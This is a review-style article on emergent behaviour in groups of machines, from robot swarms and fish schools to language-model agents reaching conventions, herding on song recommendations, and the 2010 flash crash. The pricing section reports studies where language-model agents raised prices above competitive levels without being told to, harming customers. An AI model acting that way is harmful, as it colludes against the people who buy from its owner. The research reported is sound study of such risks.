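# Collective machine behaviour: what emerges when many AI agents interact

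## What is collective machine behaviour?

Collective machine behaviour is what a group of interacting machines does as a whole. The machines may be robots moving on the same table, programs trading in the same market or chatbots exchanging messages. Engineers usually test machines one at a time, but many machines now work among others, and a group can behave in ways that those tests do not reveal. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature*, made such groups part of a wider research programme. It proposed that scientists study machines much as they study animals, by observing what they do.

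Rahwan and colleagues propose treating intelligent machines as "a new class of actors" with their own patterns of behaviour. They explain that reading the code is often not enough to understand these machines. Companies keep much of their code and training data secret, so outsiders see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even a researcher who has the code may be unable to predict what a program will do in a changing environment where it interacts with other programs. The people who build machines mostly check whether they perform an intended task, such as recognising faces. A behavioural scientist would also vary the surroundings, run randomised experiments and record unplanned effects. Studying machines this way does not make them morally responsible for their conduct. Similarly, studying how dogs behave helps to predict bites, but the owner is still responsible if a dog bites a passer-by.

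Rahwan and colleagues use the word "agent" for both simple and complex algorithms. An agent in this sense is any program or robot that makes decisions and acts on them. A language-model agent is one whose decisions come from a large language model, a system that is trained on text and answers prompts. Researchers can study agents at three scales. At the individual scale, they compare one machine across several conditions, or several machines in the same condition. At the collective scale, they study how machines interact with one another. At the third scale, they study hybrid systems, in which humans and machines influence one another, as when driverless and human-driven cars share a road.

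### Four questions about a group of machines

Rahwan and colleagues organise the explanations using a scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. In 1963 Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual develops it, what function it serves and how it evolved. The answers complement one another, so a full account of a bird's song includes both what the bird learned and the history of its species.

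A market of trading programs illustrates the first three questions. The mechanism of a single program may be a simple rule that triggers a purchase or a sale. But in a market, each program reacts to prices that the others have moved, so the mechanism of the group's behaviour includes these reactions as well as the rules. Development concerns how the programs came to trade as they do. A programmer may have written the strategy, or the program may have learned it through reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. As Rahwan and colleagues note, a program trained for long-term profit can learn peculiar short-term strategies from the market's response to its own trades. Function concerns why a strategy persists and spreads. Profitable strategies spread when developers take them to new employers or when rivals work out how they operate.

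Evolution concerns the longer history, in which early design choices and reused code constrain later machines. It can differ greatly from biological evolution. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas a useful change in one driverless car's behaviour can reach millions of others through a software update, unless a patent or a privacy law prevents it. Rahwan and colleagues judged that by 2019 computer scientists had made substantial progress on mechanism and development but had given less attention to function and evolution.

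### A school of fish

The mechanism is hardest to find when a group shows emergence, which means that its members' interactions create a pattern nobody instructed any member to produce. As an example from nature, Rahwan and colleagues cite a fish experiment whose senior researcher, Iain Couzin, is one of their co-authors.

*Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (Berdahl, Torney and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with golden shiners, freshwater fish that prefer shade. The researchers put between one and 256 fish in a tank under a moving pattern of light that darkened from the edges to the centre. Small patches of darkness also drifted about at random to imitate a changing natural environment, according to the University of Bristol's press release on the study, *The effective collective* (2013). Computer vision software tracked each fish. Lone fish swam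 almost at random, according to National Geographic's *the real wisdom of the crowds* (2013), while large schools followed the shade as it moved.

A single shiner senses how bright the water is where it happens to be, but not which direction is darker. It swims faster in bright water and slower in dark water, and it stays near its neighbours. When one side of a school enters a shadow, the fish on that side slow down while the rest keep their speed, so the whole school swings towards the shadow, as a cart turns when one wheel drags. The slower fish also crowd together, and the denser crowd attracts more fish. The school thus moves towards darker water, following a light gradient that none of its members has measured. Berdahl and colleagues contrast this with the more familiar wisdom of crowds, in which a group averages many imperfect estimates. The individual fish have no estimates of the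 direction to average.

In a later experiment, *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2017) filmed schools of 16, 32, 64 and 128 shiners, five times at each size. The fish changed course in response to their neighbours and showed no sign of sensing the gradient individually. This supports the mechanism from the first study, but larger schools did no better than smaller ones. Puckett and colleagues suspect this was because their shiners were slightly longer than those used in 2013, and a large school no longer fitted inside the dark spot. Since they tested no single fish and no school smaller than 16, their result casts doubt on the claim that performance improves steadily as fish are added, but much less doubt on the claim that a school can sense what one fish cannot.

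### A swarm of robots

The best-known machine counterpart that Rahwan and colleagues cite is a swarm of 1,024 robots, which a team at Harvard University reported in 2014. Each robot is about three centimetres wide and moves using two vibrating motors. It exchanges infrared messages with neighbours up to 10 centimetres away and can estimate a sender's distance, but not its direction, from the strength of the message. All the robots run the same program, which includes a picture of the shape they are to build.

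The robots start packed together, and the experimenters place four "seed" robots beside them to mark where the shape should begin. The seeds send out a number that grows by one each time a robot passes it on, so every robot can estimate its distance from them. Robots compare numbers with their neighbours to detect whether they are on the outer edge of the crowd. Those on the edge set off a few at a time and follow it until they reach the seeds. There, a robot computes its coordinates from its distances to at least three robots that already have coordinates and do not stand in a line. Once inside the outline, it keeps moving until it is about to leave the shape or comes close to a stationary robot with the same number. It then stops for good, and later arrivals can use it as a reference point as the shape fills up layer by layer.

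The full swarm built two shapes in this way, each in roughly 12 hours, and the team ran 11 further trials with smaller groups. Every trial produced the desired shape without human help, although some shapes came out warped. With a thousand cheap robots running for hours, some motors fail and some robots push others out of place. A robot cannot detect such faults alone, but it can detect them from the distances to its neighbours. If it is stuck, it can then restart its motors or signal to the others to go around it.

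The finished shape is hardly emergent, because every robot carried a picture of it and the designers had proved that their algorithm would produce it. The unplanned effects are better examples of emergence. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, as they do behind slow cars. Moving robots also knocked into stationary ones and left sharp corners, which caused more collisions and made the edge of the crowd increasingly ragged. Idealised mathematical models of swarms do not predict these effects, so a proof about a group's final result can hold even when much of what happens along the way is unexpected.

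Rahwan and colleagues' other examples include the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours), languages that communicating agents invent, fully autonomous transport and the bots that edit Wikipedia. The invented languages are an example of convention, an arbitrary choice that members of a group keep to because the others do. Any sound could serve as the word for "red" if everyone used it. Groups can also coordinate without their members addressing one another, through traces left in a shared environment. Biologists call this stigmergy, and ants do it when they follow one another's scent trails.

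### Where the analogy with animals fails

Groups of fish and small robots are convenient to study because a short rule describes how each member behaves. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of work on animal groups and robot collectives concerns such simple members, and that many organisms, and increasingly AI agents, are too sophisticated to describe this way. They expect machines to learn socially from other machines and from people, and people to learn from machines. Machines can also communicate instantly across the globe, while fish such as shiners react to those around them. Rahwan and colleagues cite flash crashes in financial markets as an unintended result of programs responding to each other faster than any human trader can.

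Two descendants of the fish experiment give some idea of what more capable members change. Puckett and colleagues also tested rummy-nose tetras, a species whose members do sense the light gradient individually, and these fish outperformed the shiners. In a simulation, they then computed the direction of each fish as

d = d_social + w · d_environment

where the first term points where the fish's neighbours would lead it, the second points towards darkness, and w sets the weight of the second against the first. At w = 0 the fish have only the shiners' rule of changing speed with the light. Raising w generally improved the school's performance, but it also spread the fish out, and at high values the school broke apart. Better individual perception therefore has a cost for the group if it weakens the members' attention to one another.

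Krafft, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Emergent Collective Sensing in Human Groups*, turned the task into an online game for people. The 437 participants with usable data each steered a figure across a field of hidden, shifting scores, alone or in small groups. Players saw only the score at their own position, but could see the others' positions and movements. When the field was fairly regular, scores rose with group size, and groups of five did markedly better than lone players. The fish had shown mild gains in groups of 16 and more substantial ones at 64 and 128. In a noisier field, extra players made little difference. Players explored on their own and copied selectively, and groups did better when their members copied players with higher scores, though Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that this last finding is a correlation. The experiment suggests that a group of sophisticated members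 can get the same kind of result as a school of fish through a different mechanism and at a different size, so a researcher could not identify the mechanism from the result alone.

### Do language-model agents need a new theory?

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that existing theory does not fit language-model agents. They compare these agents with those in multi-agent reinforcement learning, for years the main framework for studying artificial agents that learn from interaction. Reinforcement-learning agents start with no prior knowledge and learn to deal with one another by trial and error, as each reward adjusts the numerical weights that determine their behaviour. A language-model agent enters the group with a great deal of social knowledge, because its training text is full of people bargaining,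 quarrelling and agreeing. Its weights stay fixed while it interacts. It adapts through the text in its context, including what other agents have written, and the adaptation may vanish when that text is gone.

Ferrarotti and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of such a group depends jointly on what its members bring and the situation in which they meet. They take the term "interactionist" from psychology, where researchers long disputed whether traits or circumstances better explain a person's conduct, and interactionists study how the two combine. The usual metrics of multi-agent reinforcement learning, such as total reward and speed of convergence, reveal little about how prior knowledge affects a group, so they want experiments that separate its effect from that of the prompt and the conversation. They also call for causal methods to trace how a behaviour spreads, measures of the information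 that passes between agents, and a "sociology of machines".

The case for better experiments is convincing. The claim that older models cannot cover these agents is less so, partly because it compares them with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is only one of the older approaches. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) reviews others, including agent-based models, in which the researcher writes a fixed rule for each agent and observes what the population does. Classic examples simulate flocking birds and residential segregation. The rule can include whatever the researcher wants the agents to bring to the group, so they are not blank slates. In this respect, a language-model agent with fixed weights resembles them more than it resembles a reinforcement learner, although its rule is far more complicated.

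The definition of interactive learning that Ferrarotti and colleagues offer points the same way. For each agent i, they write

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

where h is the agent's internal state, e is what it observes of the environment and d is the information it receives from the others, which in turn depends on everyone's previous state. Nothing in this equation is peculiar to language models. With a suitable choice of f, it could describe a shiner that responds to the light and to its neighbours. The prior knowledge that is supposed to set language models apart sits inside f, where older models keep their rules.

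The older framework can also accommodate social learning. Ferrarotti and colleagues themselves review work in which general-purpose reinforcement learners came to imitate and learn from others without any mechanism designed for it. They also address the objection that models with similar training will all behave alike. They reply that identical agents can produce different collective outcomes depending on their starting conditions and on who interacts with whom. This is a fair reply, but it applies to simple agents too. About 100 of the Harvard robots formed the same rectangle ten times, and their arrangement within it varied from trial to trial.

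The older models lack a way to know f in advance. A modeller can write down the rule for a fish, but nobody can write down how a language model will respond to every possible message, so researchers have to measure its responses. Najarro and colleagues are optimistic. They compare language-model agents to the cells of a body, which are complex inside but which a biologist can treat as units when studying the whole organism. They also see a practical advantage in the fact that agents communicate in ordinary language and can leave notes in shared files, a written form of stigmergy. An experimenter can read, alter or delete this text before running the group again. The comparison with cells holds only if a few measurable features of each agent are enough to predict the group's behaviour. If outcomes instead depend on the wording of a prompt or the order of a conversation, the argument for a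 new theory is considerably stronger.

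## Do language-model agents come to agree without being told to, and can this be predicted?

Language-model agents often come to agree without being told to, at least when it doesn't matter which option they choose. Researchers can often predict the outcome, but only if they first measure how a single agent responds to the situations it will meet in the group. Testing an agent only before it has met any others can lead to the wrong prediction.

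### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play the naming game, an established model of how a population settles on a shared word. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24 and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the resulting score. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a wider group, and no points depended on group-wide agreement.

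Most pairs failed to match at first. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Groups running on Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 or on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round (a round is as many encounters as there are agents). Only the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

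All the letters were equally good, but groups settled on some far more often than others. The preferences of single agents explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and their groups settled on A. The main experiment used ten letters that did not include A. Single agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference among these ten, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

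To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and traced what a Llama 3.1 agent did. Its first choice was M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Its second choice was also balanced, because it almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. The imbalance appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. The collective bias did therefore originate in how the individual agent responded to a mixed history, so it did not show in an agent with an empty memory.

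Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement is spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents may therefore be reproducing research findings from their training text. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models took the game to have only two players. The usual advice for two players is to stick with the first letter that works. In a larger group, following this advice would delay agreement, because different pairs would stick with different letters.

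The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement. General knowledge of coordination games could well help agents match, and outsiders cannot rule this out because they cannot inspect the training data. But the literature on such games gives no reason to prefer M over Q, and the preferred letters varied from model to model.

### From one agent's responses to the group's outcome

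If the bias comes from how an agent responds to its history, a researcher could measure those responses and use them to predict what a group will do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues did this for pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word after each history, then simulated groups that chose with these probabilities. The simulations closely matched games between live models.

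They also showed that an agent's initial preference can be a misleading guide to what a group will choose. For the words "her" and "his", the four models tested had nearly identical initial preferences, but groups running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 converged on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

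Luck matters less as groups grow. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide which word the group settles on. Beyond a certain size, groups that agree always settle on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, large Llama groups never agreed.

### Overturning a convention

A group that has settled on a convention can still abandon it. In the original naming-game experiments, Flint Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority of agents that always gave the other letter, whatever their partners did. Everyone switched if the committed agents exceeded a critical share of the group; otherwise, the rest largely kept their convention. The critical share was as low as 2% in Llama 3 groups (one agent among 48) and as high as 67%, a majority, in Llama 2 groups. In a comparable experiment with people,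 it was 25%. A letter that groups already tended to favour was harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents.

These groups were well mixed, so any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) took the responses that Flint and colleagues had measured and placed the agents on networks, where each could meet only its own contacts. On the most uneven network, which had 10,000 agents, the median critical share was 35% when the committed agents held the least connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 3% when they held the best-connected positions. The network also occasionally changed which option the groups settled on. Well-mixed groups running on GPT-4o settled on "she" over "he", but most groups on a sparse network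 settled on "he".

### The majority force

Points for matching give agents a reason to coordinate. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, removed the points, along with the memory and the pairing. Their study first appeared in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the current choice of every other agent and asks it to choose again. The state of the group is a single number,

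m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N₊ and N₋ are the sizes of the two camps and N is the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models measured, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it follows the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

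If 50 agents split 30 to 20, then m = 0.2. With β = 2, an agent chooses the majority's option with probability 0.69. If every agent chose at that rate, m would rise to about 0.38, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and m would fall to about 0.10, so the group drifts back towards an even split. The change between these two behaviours comes at β = 1.

A growing majority does not always become unanimous. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent occasionally picks the other option, with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is the condition De Marzo and colleagues give for full agreement. This threshold is about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If β is between 1 and the threshold, a clear majority forms but the group almost never agrees completely.

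Larger groups thus need a stronger majority force, but for most models the measured force weakened as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which the force becomes too weak for full agreement. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues could afford only one full simulation of GPT-4 Turbo at that size. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

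Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with primates, whose groups tend to be larger in species with a larger neocortex, and with informal human groups, which they say are limited to about 200 people. The comparison is loose because the human figure concerns personal relationships maintained over years, whereas these agents only read a list of choices.

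### Does the limit apply to newer models?

These four models date from 2023 or 2024. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, used the same prompt on newer ones. Majority force did not weaken as the group grew for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and it stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Itkin concludes that none of the three has a critical size. GPT-4o still had one, which Itkin attributes to perception. It followed a 75-to-25 majority at any group size, but followed slight majorities less reliably as the list grew longer. This decline disappeared when Itkin added the tally to the prompt.

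The tally clearly matters, but "perception" may be the wrong word. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not become less sensitive to the tally as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues also found little difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o therefore seems able to identify the majority when asked, but it relies on it less consistently when asked to choose.

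Itkin also defines the critical size differently, as the group size at which β falls to 1. When β is below 1, a group has no lasting majority. De Marzo and colleagues use a stricter condition, requiring β to exceed (ln N)/2. At a constant β of 1.9, the formula predicts that about 97% of agents will hold the same option, however many agents there are, but under the stricter condition full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 45 agents. The different definitions also help explain why Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents instead of 80.

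Following the majority does no harm when the options are meaningless, but it can spread early mistakes when some options are better than others. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four of 48 songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could also see how many recommendations each song had received. For each model, the researchers ran 16 such groups of 720 agents separately to see whether the same songs won each time.

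Different songs often became hits in different groups of agents, because early recommendations attracted more recommendations. This is an information cascade, in which people or agents follow earlier choices instead of their own judgement. On average, showing the models recommendation counts shifted their choices about nine times as far from their independent judgements as showing counts had shifted people's. When the songs also appeared in order of popularity, the shift was about four times as large as in people. The comparison is rough, because the human participants heard different songs and downloaded them rather than recommending them.

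More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered by popularity. This seems to contradict the finding that more capable models follow the majority more closely, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. An agent choosing between two meaningless options has only the majority to go on, whereas a capable model can judge lyrics for itself.

### Conformity against a group's own preference

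Giordano De Marzo has said that agents which are individually aligned, meaning that they behave in line with human values, can become collectively misaligned "purely through conformity", as Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The study behind this statement is *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). It repeats the earlier experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. Because models favour some opinions over others, the formula gains a term h for this bias:

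P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses its preferred opinion with probability 0.69, and the group moves towards that opinion. But if nearly all the agents start with the other opinion, the formula predicts that about 94% will continue to hold it, because the influence of the majority outweighs the bias. At β = 2, the bias h would have to exceed about 0.27 to move such a group to the preferred opinion.

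The experiments followed this pattern. Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B moved from an even split towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. On energy, groups running on the same model always returned to renewables. According to the formula, groups could get stuck, as they did on gender, on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. On the gender question, 35 committed agents also changed the view of a group of 50, and the group kept its new view after they left.

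The mathematics is sound, but "misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of its default preference. The 100 pairs include cats versus dogs, and on many of the political questions neither side is the aligned answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that no such study has established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Conformity also did not produce the unwanted opinion by itself. Groups that started evenly split followed their bias, and groups went against it only after a lopsided start or an influx of committed agents. The study does establish that a group can remain in a state that none of its members would favour in an evenly split group.

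The effect could still matter for questions with right answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews several studies in which a unanimous majority of other agents overrode a model's own answers, including on factual questions.

### Predicting how far a post will spread

Agents on a social network see what their own contacts do, and some agents have many more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. The prompt gave each agent the post, its number of contacts and how many of them had shared the post. When 20% of its contacts had shared a post, an agent with 10 contacts shared it with a probability of at most 0.01, while an agent with 100 contacts shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

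The proportion is the same in both cases, so a forecast based on proportions alone goes wrong. On one uneven network, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, and these agents share readily. A simple average, which counted each number of contacts that occurred equally, gave them 94% of the weight and so predicted that posts would spread across the network from almost no initial sharers. In the full simulations, between 6% and 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. Forecasts based on a response measured in one large group, as in De Marzo and colleagues' first study, were also poor.

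Baumann and Starnini instead measured the response for each number of contacts separately, with 200 queries for every combination. Let f(j, k) be the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when j of them have done so. The agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time i contacts have is

F(i, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(i, k)]

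Given this input, a standard theory of cascades closely predicted how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed.

The forecast succeeded partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect a decision. The failure of the simpler forecasts is more informative, because it shows that leaving out a single variable can ruin a prediction. The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and the measurements took about two million queries per post.

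If an agent had memory, each decision would depend on earlier ones, and the formula for F would no longer hold. Researchers can measure the effect of a short, rigid memory, as the naming game shows. But each extra encounter an agent remembers roughly quadruples the number of possible histories, and nobody could list every conversation an agent might remember.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) avoid having to list every message by fitting an extended version of the magnet formula to agents' changes of opinion. Their groups, usually of 32 agents, exchanged short written arguments about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. The fitted formula predicted opinion changes on new questions, and on kinds of network absent from the fitting data, better than standard methods did. The groups did not simply settle on their initial majority opinion. On mathematics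 problems, agents with the correct answer had more influence, and discussion improved accuracy on average. Each agent saw only the latest round of messages, so the experiment does not test long memory either.

No agent in these experiments loses anything by agreeing with the others. The naming game rewards both partners equally for matching, and De Marzo's experiments have no rewards or penalties. De Marzo told Öz that agreement of this kind is only a basic requirement for complex teamwork, which the experiments did not demonstrate. It remains untested whether an agent's measured response to a majority would stay the same if the agent lost something by following it.

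## Can agents that each act sensibly produce a bad result together?

An action that is good for one agent can harm the rest of its group or people outside it. Trading programs that cause no trouble in a calm market have caused a crash by reacting to one another. Pricing programs can learn to stop competing, so their customers pay more. Agents that share a resource can each take a little too much until all of them are worse off.

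### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies suddenly dropped nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered to close 348 points down. It is the best-documented example of the flash crashes that Rahwan and colleagues attribute to programs reacting to one another. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a joint report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

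The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of outstanding offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

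The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade extremely fast and rarely hold much for long. These traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, and the price fell by about 3%. Their heavy buying and selling also pushed up the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers, but much of this volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7%, and offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level.

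At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop if prices moved too far, a reasonable precaution for any one firm. But so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent, which dealers post only because they must quote a price. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped everyone together and given buyers time to return, the firms' separate pauses removed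 buyers while orders to sell kept arriving.

### Did fast traders cause the fall?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) analyses every E-Mini trade from the day of the crash and the three days before it. From more than 15,000 accounts, the researchers picked out 16 fast traders, the most active of those that traded all day without building up large holdings. As the price fell, the statistical relationship between their holdings and the price did not change significantly from the previous days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other longer-term investors would buy. The fast traders therefore could not have absorbed the excess, even if they had stopped selling.

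In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues said that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. When a price is about to fall, these traders are often the first to sell to the last remaining buyers at the old price. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales to buyers already waiting at the best price, but 55% of those made just before the price dropped. This only makes prices move slightly sooner in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up scarce offers to buy and leaves slower traders with worse prices.

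Fast traders more likely amplified the crash than caused it, but the evidence is not conclusive. The analysis compares holdings with prices, so it cannot establish what would have happened without those traders. The CFTC later closed academic access to the data, which prevented the researchers from estimating the costs that fast traders impose on slower ones. The official report relied partly on an early version of their work, so it does not independently confirm their findings. The fund's role is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders for immediate sale, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available.

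If the fast traders' programs did behave as usual, testing one of them on an ordinary day would have given no warning of the crash. The fund's decision is harder to defend as sensible. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

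### Pricing programs that avoid competition

Nobody in the flash crash was aiming for a crash. High prices, by contrast, benefit the sellers whose programs set them.

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost them $1 each, and 100 customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $2, they share the customers and earn $50 each. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it takes all the customers and earns $90. If the other retaliates and both end up at $1.10, each earns $5. Economists call this Bertrand competition. When the sellers meet only once, the incentive to undercut pushes the price down almost to cost. At this competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. When they meet repeatedly, a seller may keep its price at $2, because undercutting gains $40 once and could lose $45 in every later round.

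In 2020, Calvano and three co-authors showed that programs can learn this restraint. Their programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward from each action by trial and error. Although nobody had programmed them to do so, they came to charge more than the competitive price, and answered a price cut with low prices that gradually rose again. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that critics doubted businesses would use such programs, because training them is slow and costly and competitors can easily exploit them.

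Language-model agents don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues put two of them in a similar market, where each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales. They instructed each agent to maximise long-term profit, but didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program. The agents could not exchange messages, yet their prices quickly rose above the competitive level. One version of the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, and another added that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but under the first, profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. The finding also held for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

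The agents' written reasoning often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with text from other runs that advised against starting a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about the danger of a price war is therefore one cause of the high prices, though there may be others.

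High prices are harder to sustain with four or five sellers than with two or three. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents, which gave future profits a lot of weight, raised prices by 22%. Three raised them by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Short-sighted agents priced competitively, as expected if the threat of future retaliation keeps prices up. Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program. However, Fish and colleagues report that their result holds when the two firms use different pricing algorithms, so the effect of mixing probably depends on which algorithms are paired. Sellers can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents played a game in which firms chose how much of each product to make, and they divided the market between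 them.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tried a market where high prices are especially hard to maintain, because the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each against itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had settled near the competitive price. The results for language-model agents depended on how the researchers connected them to the market:

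- An agent that set a price every round and saw the full record of its competitor's prices could keep prices high when it faced a copy of itself.
- An agent that saw a summary of its own profits, and chose a new set of probabilities for its prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when it faced a copy of itself.

Bichler and colleagues explain that a record of past prices makes it easy for agents to recognise and maintain a shared high price. An agent that sees only its own profits learns to charge less after trying a high price that fails. When differently connected agents competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both could still keep their prices above cost.

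The same language model may therefore collude or compete, depending on a technical choice that its owner might make only to save money, because asking a model for a price every round is expensive. Both kinds of agent also earned more than standard algorithms that were still learning the market, which gives sellers a reason to adopt them. Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities need to examine how a company deploys an agent, as well as the agent's model and prompt.

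### Social dilemmas

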